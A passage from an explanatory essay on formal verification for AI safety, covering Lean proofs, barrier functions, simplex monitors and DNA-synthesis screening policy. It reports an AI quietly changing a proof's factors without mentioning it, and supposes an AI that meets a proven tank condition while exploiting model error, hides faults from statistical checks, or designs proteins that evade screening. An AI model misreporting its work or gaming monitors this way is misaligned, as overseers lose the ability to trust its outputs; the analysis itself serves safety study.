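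Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may be unrelated to the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 while the expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, but this did not confirm the written proof.

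They found the same thing in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company had published the solution in September with a Lean proof. At one point the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs in both form and argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

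How much this matters depends on what people use. Someone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean version. An engineer who builds a simulation on the paper's four-derivative bound is relying on a result that no machine has checked. Software has the same problem if a verified program comes with an AI-written manual, because the proof covers only the program.

### Can AI turn what it knows into verified programs?

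Tegmark's plan to run verified programs instead of the networks that wrote them depends on his conjecture that more intelligent networks can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into programs. He reasons that cats can't write code and people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code, so a superintelligent AI should be able to do this for much more.

The mathematical results are evidence for his conjecture. Within about a year, AI models went from failing most short Lean exercises to producing millions of lines that pass every check. But mathematics suits the conjecture unusually well because its results already come with precise statements, which many other skills lack.

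Recognising birds in photographs is one of these. A network that does this is, in a sense, already a program made up of millions of learned numbers, so exporting it is trivial. But nobody can write a specification for the task, as with Wayne's program for telling parks from birds, so even if a cleverer AI wrote a shorter or clearer program, there would be nothing to prove it against.

Chess shows that a skill can be specified exactly and still be hard to write as a short, fast program. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but it would take far too long to finish. Looking up stored answers is fast, but the tables of perfect play for positions with at most seven pieces already take up more than 16 terabytes. For positions with more pieces, strong players rely on judgment and chess networks on learned evaluations, and nobody knows a short, fast program that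 reproduces either exactly.

In 2024, Tegmark's group tested a method that analyses the internal workings of small neural networks and turns what they have learned into Python code. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. That is encouraging for a first attempt, although short programs should exist for tasks like these. Current AI models may do better by writing the code themselves.

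The conjecture could also be true without solving the safety problem. Suppose one network has 100 skills and can export 20 of them, and its successor has 1,000 and can export 300. The exportable fraction rises from 20% to 30%, but the number of skills people can use only by running the network rises from 80 to 700. If companies and governments most value skills among those 700, they will want to run the network anyway.

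In his talk, Tegmark gives the example of a scientist who discovers a better algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. People would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist in the rocket to steer. This works because physics provides a good model of the flight and engineers can specify where the rocket must not go. It would work less well for a skill like keeping a frightened crew calm.

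## Control policies and engineered physical systems

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as a thermostat's rule for when to turn on the heating. Its effects depend on the physical world as well as code, so any proof about them needs a world model. The usual safety claim is that the system stays within a set of safe states from every permitted starting state and under every disturbance in the model.

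### Sets that a system can't leave

A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but no driver can stop it in time. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the car can still stop.

If a car's brakes reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, it needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. As long as the distance d to a wall ahead is at least v²/16, the driver can keep it that way by braking. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of states control invariant if, as here, some choice of control can always keep the system inside it. Under a fixed policy, a set is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside.

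A barrier function describes the boundary of such a set with a single number. For the car it could be B = v²/16 − d, which is zero or less while the car can still stop and positive once it can't. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for a barrier function to prove safety:

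- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the motion of the system makes B fall.

The system starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

### A controller for a water tank

Let x be the water level in a tank, measured in centimetres above or below a target. Each minute a pump changes the level by u, and leaks and inflows change it by w. The next level is

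x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1

The tank is safe while |x| ≤ 10. Suppose the policy u(x) satisfies

|x + u(x)| ≤ 9 whenever |x| ≤ 10

Then |x'| ≤ |x + u(x)| + |w| ≤ 9 + 1 = 10, so a level that starts in the safe range is still there after one minute and, by the same argument, after every later minute. The barrier function is |x| − 10.

This argument doesn't depend on how the policy works. The rule u = −x/2 passes, because it brings the level to within 5 cm of the target before the disturbance. A neural network with a billion parameters also passes if its outputs satisfy the inequality. A policy that never runs the pump fails, because a level of 10 can become 11.

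If the real disturbances reach 1.5, a policy that leaves the level at 9 can end up at 10.5, outside the safe range. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about w was false. The rule u = −x/2 would have kept the level in the safe range, at 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. An AI with the goal of making the tank overflow could satisfy the proven condition and still hold the level at 9 all day, so that a small error in the model would be enough to cause an overflow.

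A barrier function shows that the level stays in range but not that it returns to the target. To prove that it returns, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. With u = −x/2 and no disturbance, V = x² works. A level of 8 becomes 4 and then 2, so V goes from 64 to 16 to 4. With disturbances of up to 1, V is guaranteed to fall only while |x| is above 2, so engineers can prove only that the level settles to within about 2 cm of the target.

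### Learned certificates

Few real systems are simple enough for someone to guess a suitable function. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains a small neural network to serve as V. The network first learns to meet the conditions at a random sample of states. A solver then searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and the network trains again. In one example with two variables, the solver found a counterexample in each of the first two rounds and proved in the third that none remained. The loop may never finish, but if it does, the network is a certificate.

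An AI can learn the policy and the certificate V together. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) did this for a pendulum and a path-following system in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Their verifier divides the region into cells and calculates an upper limit on how much V can change in one step from each cell. If every limit is below zero, V falls everywhere in the region. They leave out a small zone around the target, where V falls too slowly for the software to confirm, so they don't prove that the pendulum comes completely to rest.

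Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the check into the training. Their program computes the training error for whole sets of states rather than single states, so an error of zero is itself a proof. People then have to trust the code that computes the error.

### How large a system can be

Verification gets harder as the number of state variables grows. These are the numbers needed to describe the system at one moment. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed, while a drone has ten or more. If a verifier divides each variable into 20 ranges, there are 400 combinations for the pendulum and about 10 trillion for a ten-variable drone.

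In *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural networks with solvers failed beyond two variables on a deliberately dense test system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a certified controller for a three-variable system in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) proves that systems with up to six variables stay within a set.

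*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies a neural network controller for a full ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone, with less than ten minutes of training. The method checks the corners of a box, which has 2^10 = 1,024 corners with ten variables and would have about 10^30 with 100.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, went much further by using monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a state variable later. On a motorway, for example, more cars now never means fewer cars later. If the only danger is too many cars, the corner of a cell with the most cars is its worst case, and a verifier can ignore most of the rest of the cell. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic model with 1,000 variables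 in about nine minutes, and a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a large power grid, in about 13 minutes. On these problems, one of the two rival methods didn't finish within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory.

The oscillator network is a simplified simulation, far from a real grid controller. Its states count as dangerous only when some variable is too high, whereas a real grid also fails when its frequency or voltage is too low. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the computation needed for verification is still a serious obstacle for general systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes very large networks as a fundamental challenge for this reason.

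The method in *SCORE* handled 500 variables by sampling states and estimating the worst case statistically. This is useful against accidents but weaker than a proof, especially against faults an AI has hidden on purpose.

### A monitor and a backup

People can often avoid verifying the AI's policy. In the tank, a small program could check each action just before the pump carries it out. Given the current level x and the proposed change u, it only has to test whether |x + u| ≤ 9. If the test fails, the program discards the AI's action and applies u = −x/2 instead. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. It combines an untrusted advanced controller, a monitor, and a simple backup that has been formally verified.

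Suppose the monitor checks the car every half second, and the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. The AI proposes holding the car's speed, which would leave 30 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. Half a second later, the AI proposes the same again. That would leave only 20 metres, so the monitor hands control to the backup, which brakes at once and stops the car 5 metres from the wall. The proof only has to cover the next one or two steps, because the backup handles everything after that. Ammann recommended this design to critics who doubted that guarantees could last for long periods.

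The American F-16 fighter jet already has a similar system, which continually calculates whether the aircraft could still pull up in time and takes over from the pilot just before it couldn't. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Google's data centres use a looser version. In 2018, Google's AI company DeepMind reported that an AI was directly controlling their cooling, and that two separate sets of checks compared each action with limits chosen by the operators. Neither system provides a full formal proof, but both show that a gatekeeper can be fast enough to use.

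The design needs a backup that can keep the system safe from any state the AI leaves it in. Stopping can work for a car but not for an aircraft in flight, and shutting down a power grid causes the blackout the operator wants to prevent. The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, the monitor has to enforce a limit of 8 cm instead of 9 cm.

Monitors can also test the world model. After each minute, the tank's monitor can calculate the disturbance as x' − x − u, and a value of 1.3 would show that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This seems too strong, because the guarantee only holds if the model is right, and the monitor tests that condition. But the monitor detects the error only after the disturbance. If the AI had left the level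 at 9, a first disturbance of 1.5 would take the level out of range before the monitor detected the error. With a limit of 8, the level would reach 9.5 and the backup would have time to act.

### Are physical models good enough?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks people won't find bounds that are both true and tight enough to be useful. Andrew Dickson doubts that models of complicated physical systems can support strong guarantees, partly because nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Ammann replies that a sound model only has to set bounds that reality stays within, and that conservative bounds need much less data.

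In the tank example, which side is right depends on W, the largest disturbance the model allows. A safe policy has to satisfy |x + u(x)| ≤ 10 − W. With W = 1 this is easy. With W = 9 the pump has to bring the level to within 1 cm of the target every minute, which may need a much bigger pump. With W = 11 no policy can pass, because even a level exactly on target could end up 11 cm away, beyond the 10 cm limit. An engineer who chose W = 11 to be sure of covering every disturbance would have a true model, but couldn't use it to verify any controller.

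How far a limit can be trusted also depends on where it comes from. If water enters the tank through a narrow pipe, the size of the pipe limits the inflow, whatever the weather or an opponent does. But if the limit on wind gusts comes from ten years of records, a stronger gust could still occur. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems that simple models describe well. For example, the tank's owner could fit a narrower pipe to reduce the maximum inflow.

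Researchers sometimes make the model less realistic so that a proof becomes possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a task on the stability of a drone's neural controller. The task replaces the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to approximate them, because verifiers can handle the network more easily. Without a limit on the approximation error, a successful proof applies only to the approximated drone.

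### Five kinds of system

Industrial processes mostly support Ammann's position. A reactor's volume limits how much fuel it can hold, and the amount of fuel limits how much heat it can release. Operators can usually shut a plant down safely, and many plants already have independent safety systems that do this when the pressure gets too high. The critics' case is stronger for reactions that nobody has studied well and for old plants with corroded pipes.

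Power grids are a mixed case for formal checking. Physics describes the load on a power line well, and operators already plan so that the grid survives the loss of any single large component. But several components can fail together. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost power from an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators almost at once. The combined loss was far more than the 1,000 megawatts of backup power the operator was holding, as in the tank example with a disturbance of 1.5. An automatic system then cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid, as its designers had intended.

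Proving that a neural network keeps a whole power grid stable is harder than checking a schedule against line limits. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme she directs, Ammann accepts that a conventional proof of stability may not be feasible and hopes learned certificates will work instead.

Engineers have good models of normal aircraft flight, and Airbus has used automatic tools to prove that flight-control software can't fail from errors such as division by zero. Sensor faults and damage are harder to model. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. A proof that assumed correct readings would not have ruled this out.

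Trains are the easiest vehicles to verify, since they run on fixed tracks and can nearly always stop safely. Engineers proved key parts of the software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Cars are harder because they share the road with people and their braking depends on the weather. A car that normally stops in 25 metres would need 200 on ice that reduces its braking to 1 metre per second squared. A monitor could always assume ice, but the car would then have to drive very slowly even on dry roads. The car also has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody can write a specification for that. A proof can therefore show that the car brakes in time for any obstacle it detects, but it can't rule out that the car will miss one.

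A robot that works near people can be verified if it only has to keep its distance. Safety standards commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so an arm that takes half a second to stop must start braking when the person is 0.8 metres away plus the distance the arm travels while stopping. This calculation doesn't help with a robot that lifts patients out of bed, because it has to touch them and the harm depends on how frail they are. Even contact with a ball is hard to model. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers simulated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proven a limit on the simulation's error.

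The critics are probably right about cars in cities and robots that care for people, and Ammann is probably right about trains, many industrial plants and the routine operation of power grids.

### What verified control might be worth

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the benefits of AI in areas like grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design run to hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This figure is a target rather than a measurement, since elsewhere in the plan she describes it as the potential of a mature deployment and as a condition for choosing which applications to fund.

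The figure is plausible for grids. Balancing supply and demand in Britain has recently cost more than £2 billion a year, so a saving of 10% would be worth over £200 million. But most of that saving would come from better schedules, whether or not anyone proved them safe. Formal checking could add only the savings from schedules that operators would otherwise be too cautious to accept, and nobody has estimated how large those savings are.

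The plan cites no deployed grid controller in support of the figure. Its evidence that verified systems can withstand attack is DARPA's helicopter, and the programme now puts cybersecurity first. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. If a grid operator ran a verified AI controller for a year and published the savings, both sides would have evidence to argue from.

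Money saved would also be a poor guide to the coverage share when uses are weighted by expected harm. The 2019 failure lasted less than an hour for most customers, but a long national blackout could kill people. A monitor that does nothing in an ordinary year, and so saves no money, might still provide most of the reduction in harm that comes from formal checks.

### Bridges and buildings

Instead of proving a bridge safe, structural engineers follow design codes, which are published rules with safety factors, and use simulations for details the rules don't cover. European codes, for example, typically multiply both a bridge's own weight and the road traffic on it by 1.35. If a beam carries 100 tonnes of bridge and up to 60 tonnes of traffic, it must be strong enough for

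1.35 × 100 + 1.35 × 60 = 216 tonnes

although the expected maximum is 160. A machine can check this sum and many others like it, so a large part of compliance with the code could be formally checkable. Whether a bridge that complies will stand is a different claim. The factors come from theory, tests and a long history of failures, and they are meant to cover weak steel, careless construction and overloaded lorries without a separate model of each.

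Safety factors work badly when a design fails in a way that the rules don't cover. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States allowed for steady wind pressure but not for the twisting that wind could cause. In 1940, four months after it opened, the bridge collapsed in a wind of about 64 kilometres an hour. London's Millennium Bridge could easily carry the crowds that walked across it in June 2000, but it swayed because people unconsciously adjusted their steps to its sideways motion. The operators closed it after two days and later fitted dampers.

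Accidents like these are rare because most new bridges resemble old ones. An AI might propose much more unusual designs, for example to save steel, and the record of conventional bridges would then be less reassuring. However, engineers have months to study a design before anyone builds it, while a monitor on a drone has a few milliseconds to check an action. In that time, engineers can run several independent simulations and test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

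## Biological and chemical designs

A DNA sequence is even easier to write down precisely than the design of a bridge. It is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each of which takes two bits to store. One small virus that infects bacteria has a genome of about 5,400 letters, so its complete design fits in less than 1.5 kilobytes. A laboratory that orders a sequence can read the DNA that arrives and compare it with the order letter by letter. Chemists can also write most molecules as strings, such as CCO for ethanol in one common notation.

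None of this shows whether a design will hurt people. A glass of wine does most adults little harm, but a large enough dose of ethanol kills. Peanut protein is safe for most people but deadly to a few. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children but did little harm to most of their mothers. The harm depends on the dose, the body and the circumstances, which the string of letters doesn't describe. A checker for "harmless to people" would need a complete formal model of all of these, including how cells respond, and none exists.

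Biological and chemical designs are a tiny part of what people ask AI for, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions. These designs may therefore count heavily in a coverage share weighted by expected harm.

### Proofs about reactions and DNA circuits

Formal verification does exist in chemistry. A chemical reaction network is a list of reactions, which can be as short as

X₁ + X₂ → Y

Here one molecule of X₁ and one of X₂ combine to make one of Y. Suppose a test tube starts with n₁ molecules of X₁, n₂ of X₂ and none of Y, and write x₁, x₂ and y for the numbers at any later moment. Each reaction uses up one X₁ and adds one Y, so x₁ + y always equals n₁. In the same way, x₂ + y always equals n₂. The reactions stop when X₁ or X₂ runs out. If X₁ runs out, then y = n₁, and because x₂ = n₂ − n₁ can't be negative, n₁ is the smaller of the two starting numbers (or they are equal). The same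 argument works for X₂, so the tube always ends with

y = min(n₁, n₂)

With 300 molecules of X₁ and 500 of X₂, there will be 300 of Y, whatever order the molecules collide in.

Engineers can build circuits out of DNA. They choose the sequences so that one strand pushes another off a third, and the freed strand sets off the next step. A model checker can search the states that such a circuit can reach for wrong answers. In 2012 Matthew Lakin and colleagues used one to find design flaws in DNA circuits without having to build them.

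These proofs apply to the model, which usually assumes that strands interact only where the designers intended. In a real test tube, some strands come loose without a trigger, which engineers call a leak. If a leak adds five molecules of Y, the tube ends with 305 instead of 300, because x₁ + y no longer equals n₁. The model also leaves out the human body, so a proof that the circuit computes a minimum can't show that its strands would be harmless in someone's blood.

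### Four ways to check a design

Comparing a sequence with an approved list is the check that comes closest to a proof. A biosafety board decides which sequences are acceptable, and a machine makes a sequence only if it is on the list. The comparison takes a fraction of a second and establishes that the board approved this exact sequence. It fails if the board made a mistake. It also blocks everything the board hasn't considered, which is a serious drawback in research because biologists routinely order variants of a gene to see what changes. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two.

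Lists of banned items don't block new work, but they also miss new dangers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists certain chemicals and defines some families of chemicals by their structure, so a machine can check whether a molecule belongs to one of them. But the treaty also covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, so a machine can't tell the two uses apart by checking the molecule.

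DNA suppliers mostly screen orders for resemblance to known hazards. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his use software to compare each order with databases of pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The comparison usually takes minutes at most, but an investigation can take days.

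The rule for a match can be quite precise. Under the 2024 US framework, as summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match was a sequence from an organism or toxin on a federal control list, unless it was identical to one found in an unregulated organism. A machine could check whether a supplier had applied this rule correctly, so screening by resemblance is in a sense formally checkable. But there is a wide specification gap between "doesn't resemble anything on the list" and "isn't dangerous". The rule may flag a harmless gene from a dangerous bacterium or miss a new hazard. Gammack says the method becomes less reliable when AI designs sequences that are less obviously related to anything in nature.

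A learned model could help check biological designs by predicting a sequence's function. Such a model trains on sequences with known effects and can then assess a new one in seconds or minutes. A startup called Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to a Wired article listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Even if this is true, a prediction that a sequence is harmless shows only that the model found nothing suspicious. The model's error rate on test sequences is a poor guide to its accuracy on a design unlike any of them, and no one can inspect its reasoning for mistakes.

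Laboratory and clinical tests show what a substance does. Tests on cells can take days or weeks, tests on animals months, and clinical trials years. The results cover only the subjects, doses and period tested. In 1993, American researchers gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients after animal tests had shown no sign of serious liver damage. Several patients' livers began to fail after about two months, and five died. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a suspected pathogen, and to test it at all they would first have to make it, which is what a gatekeeper is supposed to prevent.

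### A million orders

Screening has another difficulty, which is that almost everyone who orders DNA is harmless. Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. Their software has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of dangerous orders, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.) On average, the result would be:

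| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless orders | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The software flags about 10,000 orders, of which only about 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If each flagged order takes an hour to investigate, the work would keep five or six people busy for a year. Because nearly all the orders they investigate would be innocent, they may start to clear them without much thought.

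Raising the sensitivity wouldn't help much with this. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the flagged orders to about 1,000, of which 1 in 100 would be dangerous. Even without that change, a second check on the customer would help. If it cleared 99% of the harmless orders that the software flagged and kept 90% of the dangerous ones flagged, about 100 harmless orders and 9 dangerous ones would remain, and people could examine those closely.

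The software also has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous orders (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). That risk may be acceptable when the customers are careless, but it is high if one of the orders could start a pandemic.

The 99% is also an average over a set of test sequences. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset*, for example, compares screening tools on a test set from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. An AI trying to design a dangerous sequence that passes screening won't produce a random sample from such a test set. The sensitivity for its designs could be much lower than 99%, and nobody can measure it in advance. A proof would not have this weakness, which is why advocates of guaranteed safe AI became interested in DNA.

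### What the advocates proposed to prove

The advocates and their critics disagree partly about what the proposal was. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagined a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. They argued that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. An AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues later suggested proving that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound for a given machine and sequence.

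Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will be able to derive such proofs in the near term. Somebody would first have to specify harm, and a sequence can cause harm in more than one way. It might be a virus's genome, or someone might insert it directly into a human cell's DNA. Even for viruses alone, Dickson thinks the only way to predict the effect precisely is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, and its designers chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as easy to simulate as that one, simulating two years in one body would take about 2 × 10^18 times as much computation.

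The simulation would also need a starting state. Dickson points out that Google scientists' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would describe only one person.

Hatfield-Dodds is even more pessimistic, saying in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He mentions that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and that they recently discovered some in the gut that assembles itself into shapes with no known purpose.

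Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe for humans. They assumed an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. In a comment on Dickson's post, he agreed that AI can't yet tell whether a sequence is harmful, and suggested that a governing body could sign each acceptable sequence cryptographically. The synthesis machine would contain a secure chip that checks the signature and erases its own keys if anyone tampers with it. The property to prove is then only

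the machine makes sequence s ⟹ s carries a valid signature

This is an ordinary specification for software and hardware. The proof doesn't need a model of the human body, because people have already decided what counts as safe. It does need a model of the attacker, who might open the machine and bypass the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. The proof also can't prevent anyone from building a machine without the chip.

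Dickson's reading was still reasonable, because "provably safe for humans" is a much stronger claim than "on the approved list". Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the proposal and ignored narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Dickson's argument refutes the 2023 wording about biochemical design, but not Omohundro's narrower claim about signatures. That claim is less useful, because a board of people would still have to judge every new sequence that an AI designs.

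### Ammann's test for viruses

Ammann tried to defend a claim between these two. She argues that guaranteeing a virus won't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. A bound is enough, as with the conservative models of a power grid. A virus has to get inside a cell to reproduce, so she suggests examining every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, she concludes that the virus is not virulent.

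A virus with 10 proteins and 3,000 human surface proteins would give 30,000 pairs. For each pair, Ammann would model only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, which is far easier than simulating 36 trillion cells. This approach also shows that Dickson was wrong to treat exact prediction as the only way to get a guarantee.

However, the test has gaps even for viruses. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a list of proteins isn't enough. Surface proteins also vary from person to person. It is harder still to show that a given pair can't let the virus into a cell. Current software learns from examples to predict how proteins fit together, and nobody has proven a limit on its error. Until somebody derives one from physics, Ammann's test is a prediction by a learned model, repeated 30,000 times. With so many pairs, even a small error rate matters. If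 the software wrongly called one dangerous pair in a thousand harmless, it would clear about one in a thousand viruses that had only one dangerous pair.

The test leaves out much of biology, including some toxins. Some snake venoms would pass because they kill by interfering with blood clotting, which doesn't require entering a cell. Peanut protein, which can kill people who are allergic to it, would also pass. A separate test for toxins would need a list of every process in the body that a molecule could disrupt, and it would have to account for dose. Ammann's argument works for viruses because they all have to get through the same barrier, but toxins have no equivalent barrier in common.

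The test also protects only people. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects humans, but the British outbreak of 2001 led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost about £8 billion. Extending the test to animals would require a separate list of surface molecules for each important species. Crops need a different argument, because many plant viruses enter through wounds that insects make rather than through a surface protein.

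Some useful medicines would fail the test because they do what it forbids. Gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that can kill children in infancy, uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 also used a virus that enters human cells but can't multiply there. Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies. A government could exempt such products, but it would then be relying on clinical trials for them.

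Ammann's longer-term plan is meant to avoid this loss. Researchers would mark every fragment of DNA whose protein might help a virus enter human cells, and develop an antibody to neutralise each one. Synthesis machines would block only the fragments for which no antibody works. Hospitals could make the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would look for the marked fragments in the environment. Ammann calls this a "civilisational immune system", says it is too hard for current capabilities, and offers it mainly as an illustration. It might be a good defence, but laboratory and clinical tests would be needed to show whether an antibody protects patients, so most of the safety case would rest on those tests rather than on proof.

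### AI-designed genomes and proteins

Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. All of them infect bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments. According to their 2025 preprint, the researchers tested about 300 designs, so roughly 95% failed. They needed laboratory tests to find the ones that worked.

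The 16 viruses would presumably pass Ammann's test, because viruses of this kind can't reproduce in human cells. That result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the viruses are harmless, because a virus that killed useful bacteria in the gut would also pass.

AI-designed proteins have gone through the same sequence of design and testing. In January 2025, a team that included the biochemist David Baker reported that small proteins designed with AI neutralised toxins from snake venom. The evidence was that mice survived otherwise lethal doses of toxin. In another project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Hindustan Times reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. Cost was a good target for an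 AI because the laboratory could measure it after each round, but no comparable instrument measures whether a new protein is safe for people.

A study in Science in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers released fixes before the paper was published. Screening normally improves this way, so a supplier's protection depends on people continuing to look for weaknesses and on the supplier installing the updates. A proof about a fixed specification would remain valid, although a board would still have to keep revising its approved list.

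Few checks happen at the design stage. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. The research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience put 13 tools in their highest risk category. Eight of those are open-source, so their developers can't withdraw them from people who already have copies. Checks would therefore be more effective at the point where DNA is made, since most people who want to use a design have to order the DNA or print it on a machine.

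### Screening rules

Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and Gammack says the industry still runs largely on an honour system. A supplier that skips screening saves money and may win the order.

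Under the 2024 American framework, suppliers were due to start screening for sequences with dangerous functions on 13 October 2026, whether or not those sequences resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. The delay isn't surprising, because there is no definition of danger that a machine can apply, as there is for resemblance.

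The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with NIST-verified software, check who their customers are, and report flagged orders. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test the software by trying to defeat it. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

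One requirement closely resembles Omohundro's proposal. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. A manufacturer could write this as a formal specification and prove that the machine's software obeys it. But the authorisation would come from screening software rather than from a board's list of approved sequences. If the screener passed a dangerous design, the machine would make it even if its own software had been proved correct.

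"Verified" has its looser meaning here too, since NIST will verify the screeners by testing them. Testing is probably the best available method, because it can reveal hazards that the matching algorithm misses, while a formal proof could show only that the software follows the algorithm.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, which campaigns for tighter controls on biological and nuclear threats, wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers, and bills in both chambers would broaden the screening requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American effort with similar ones in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, even without a treaty.

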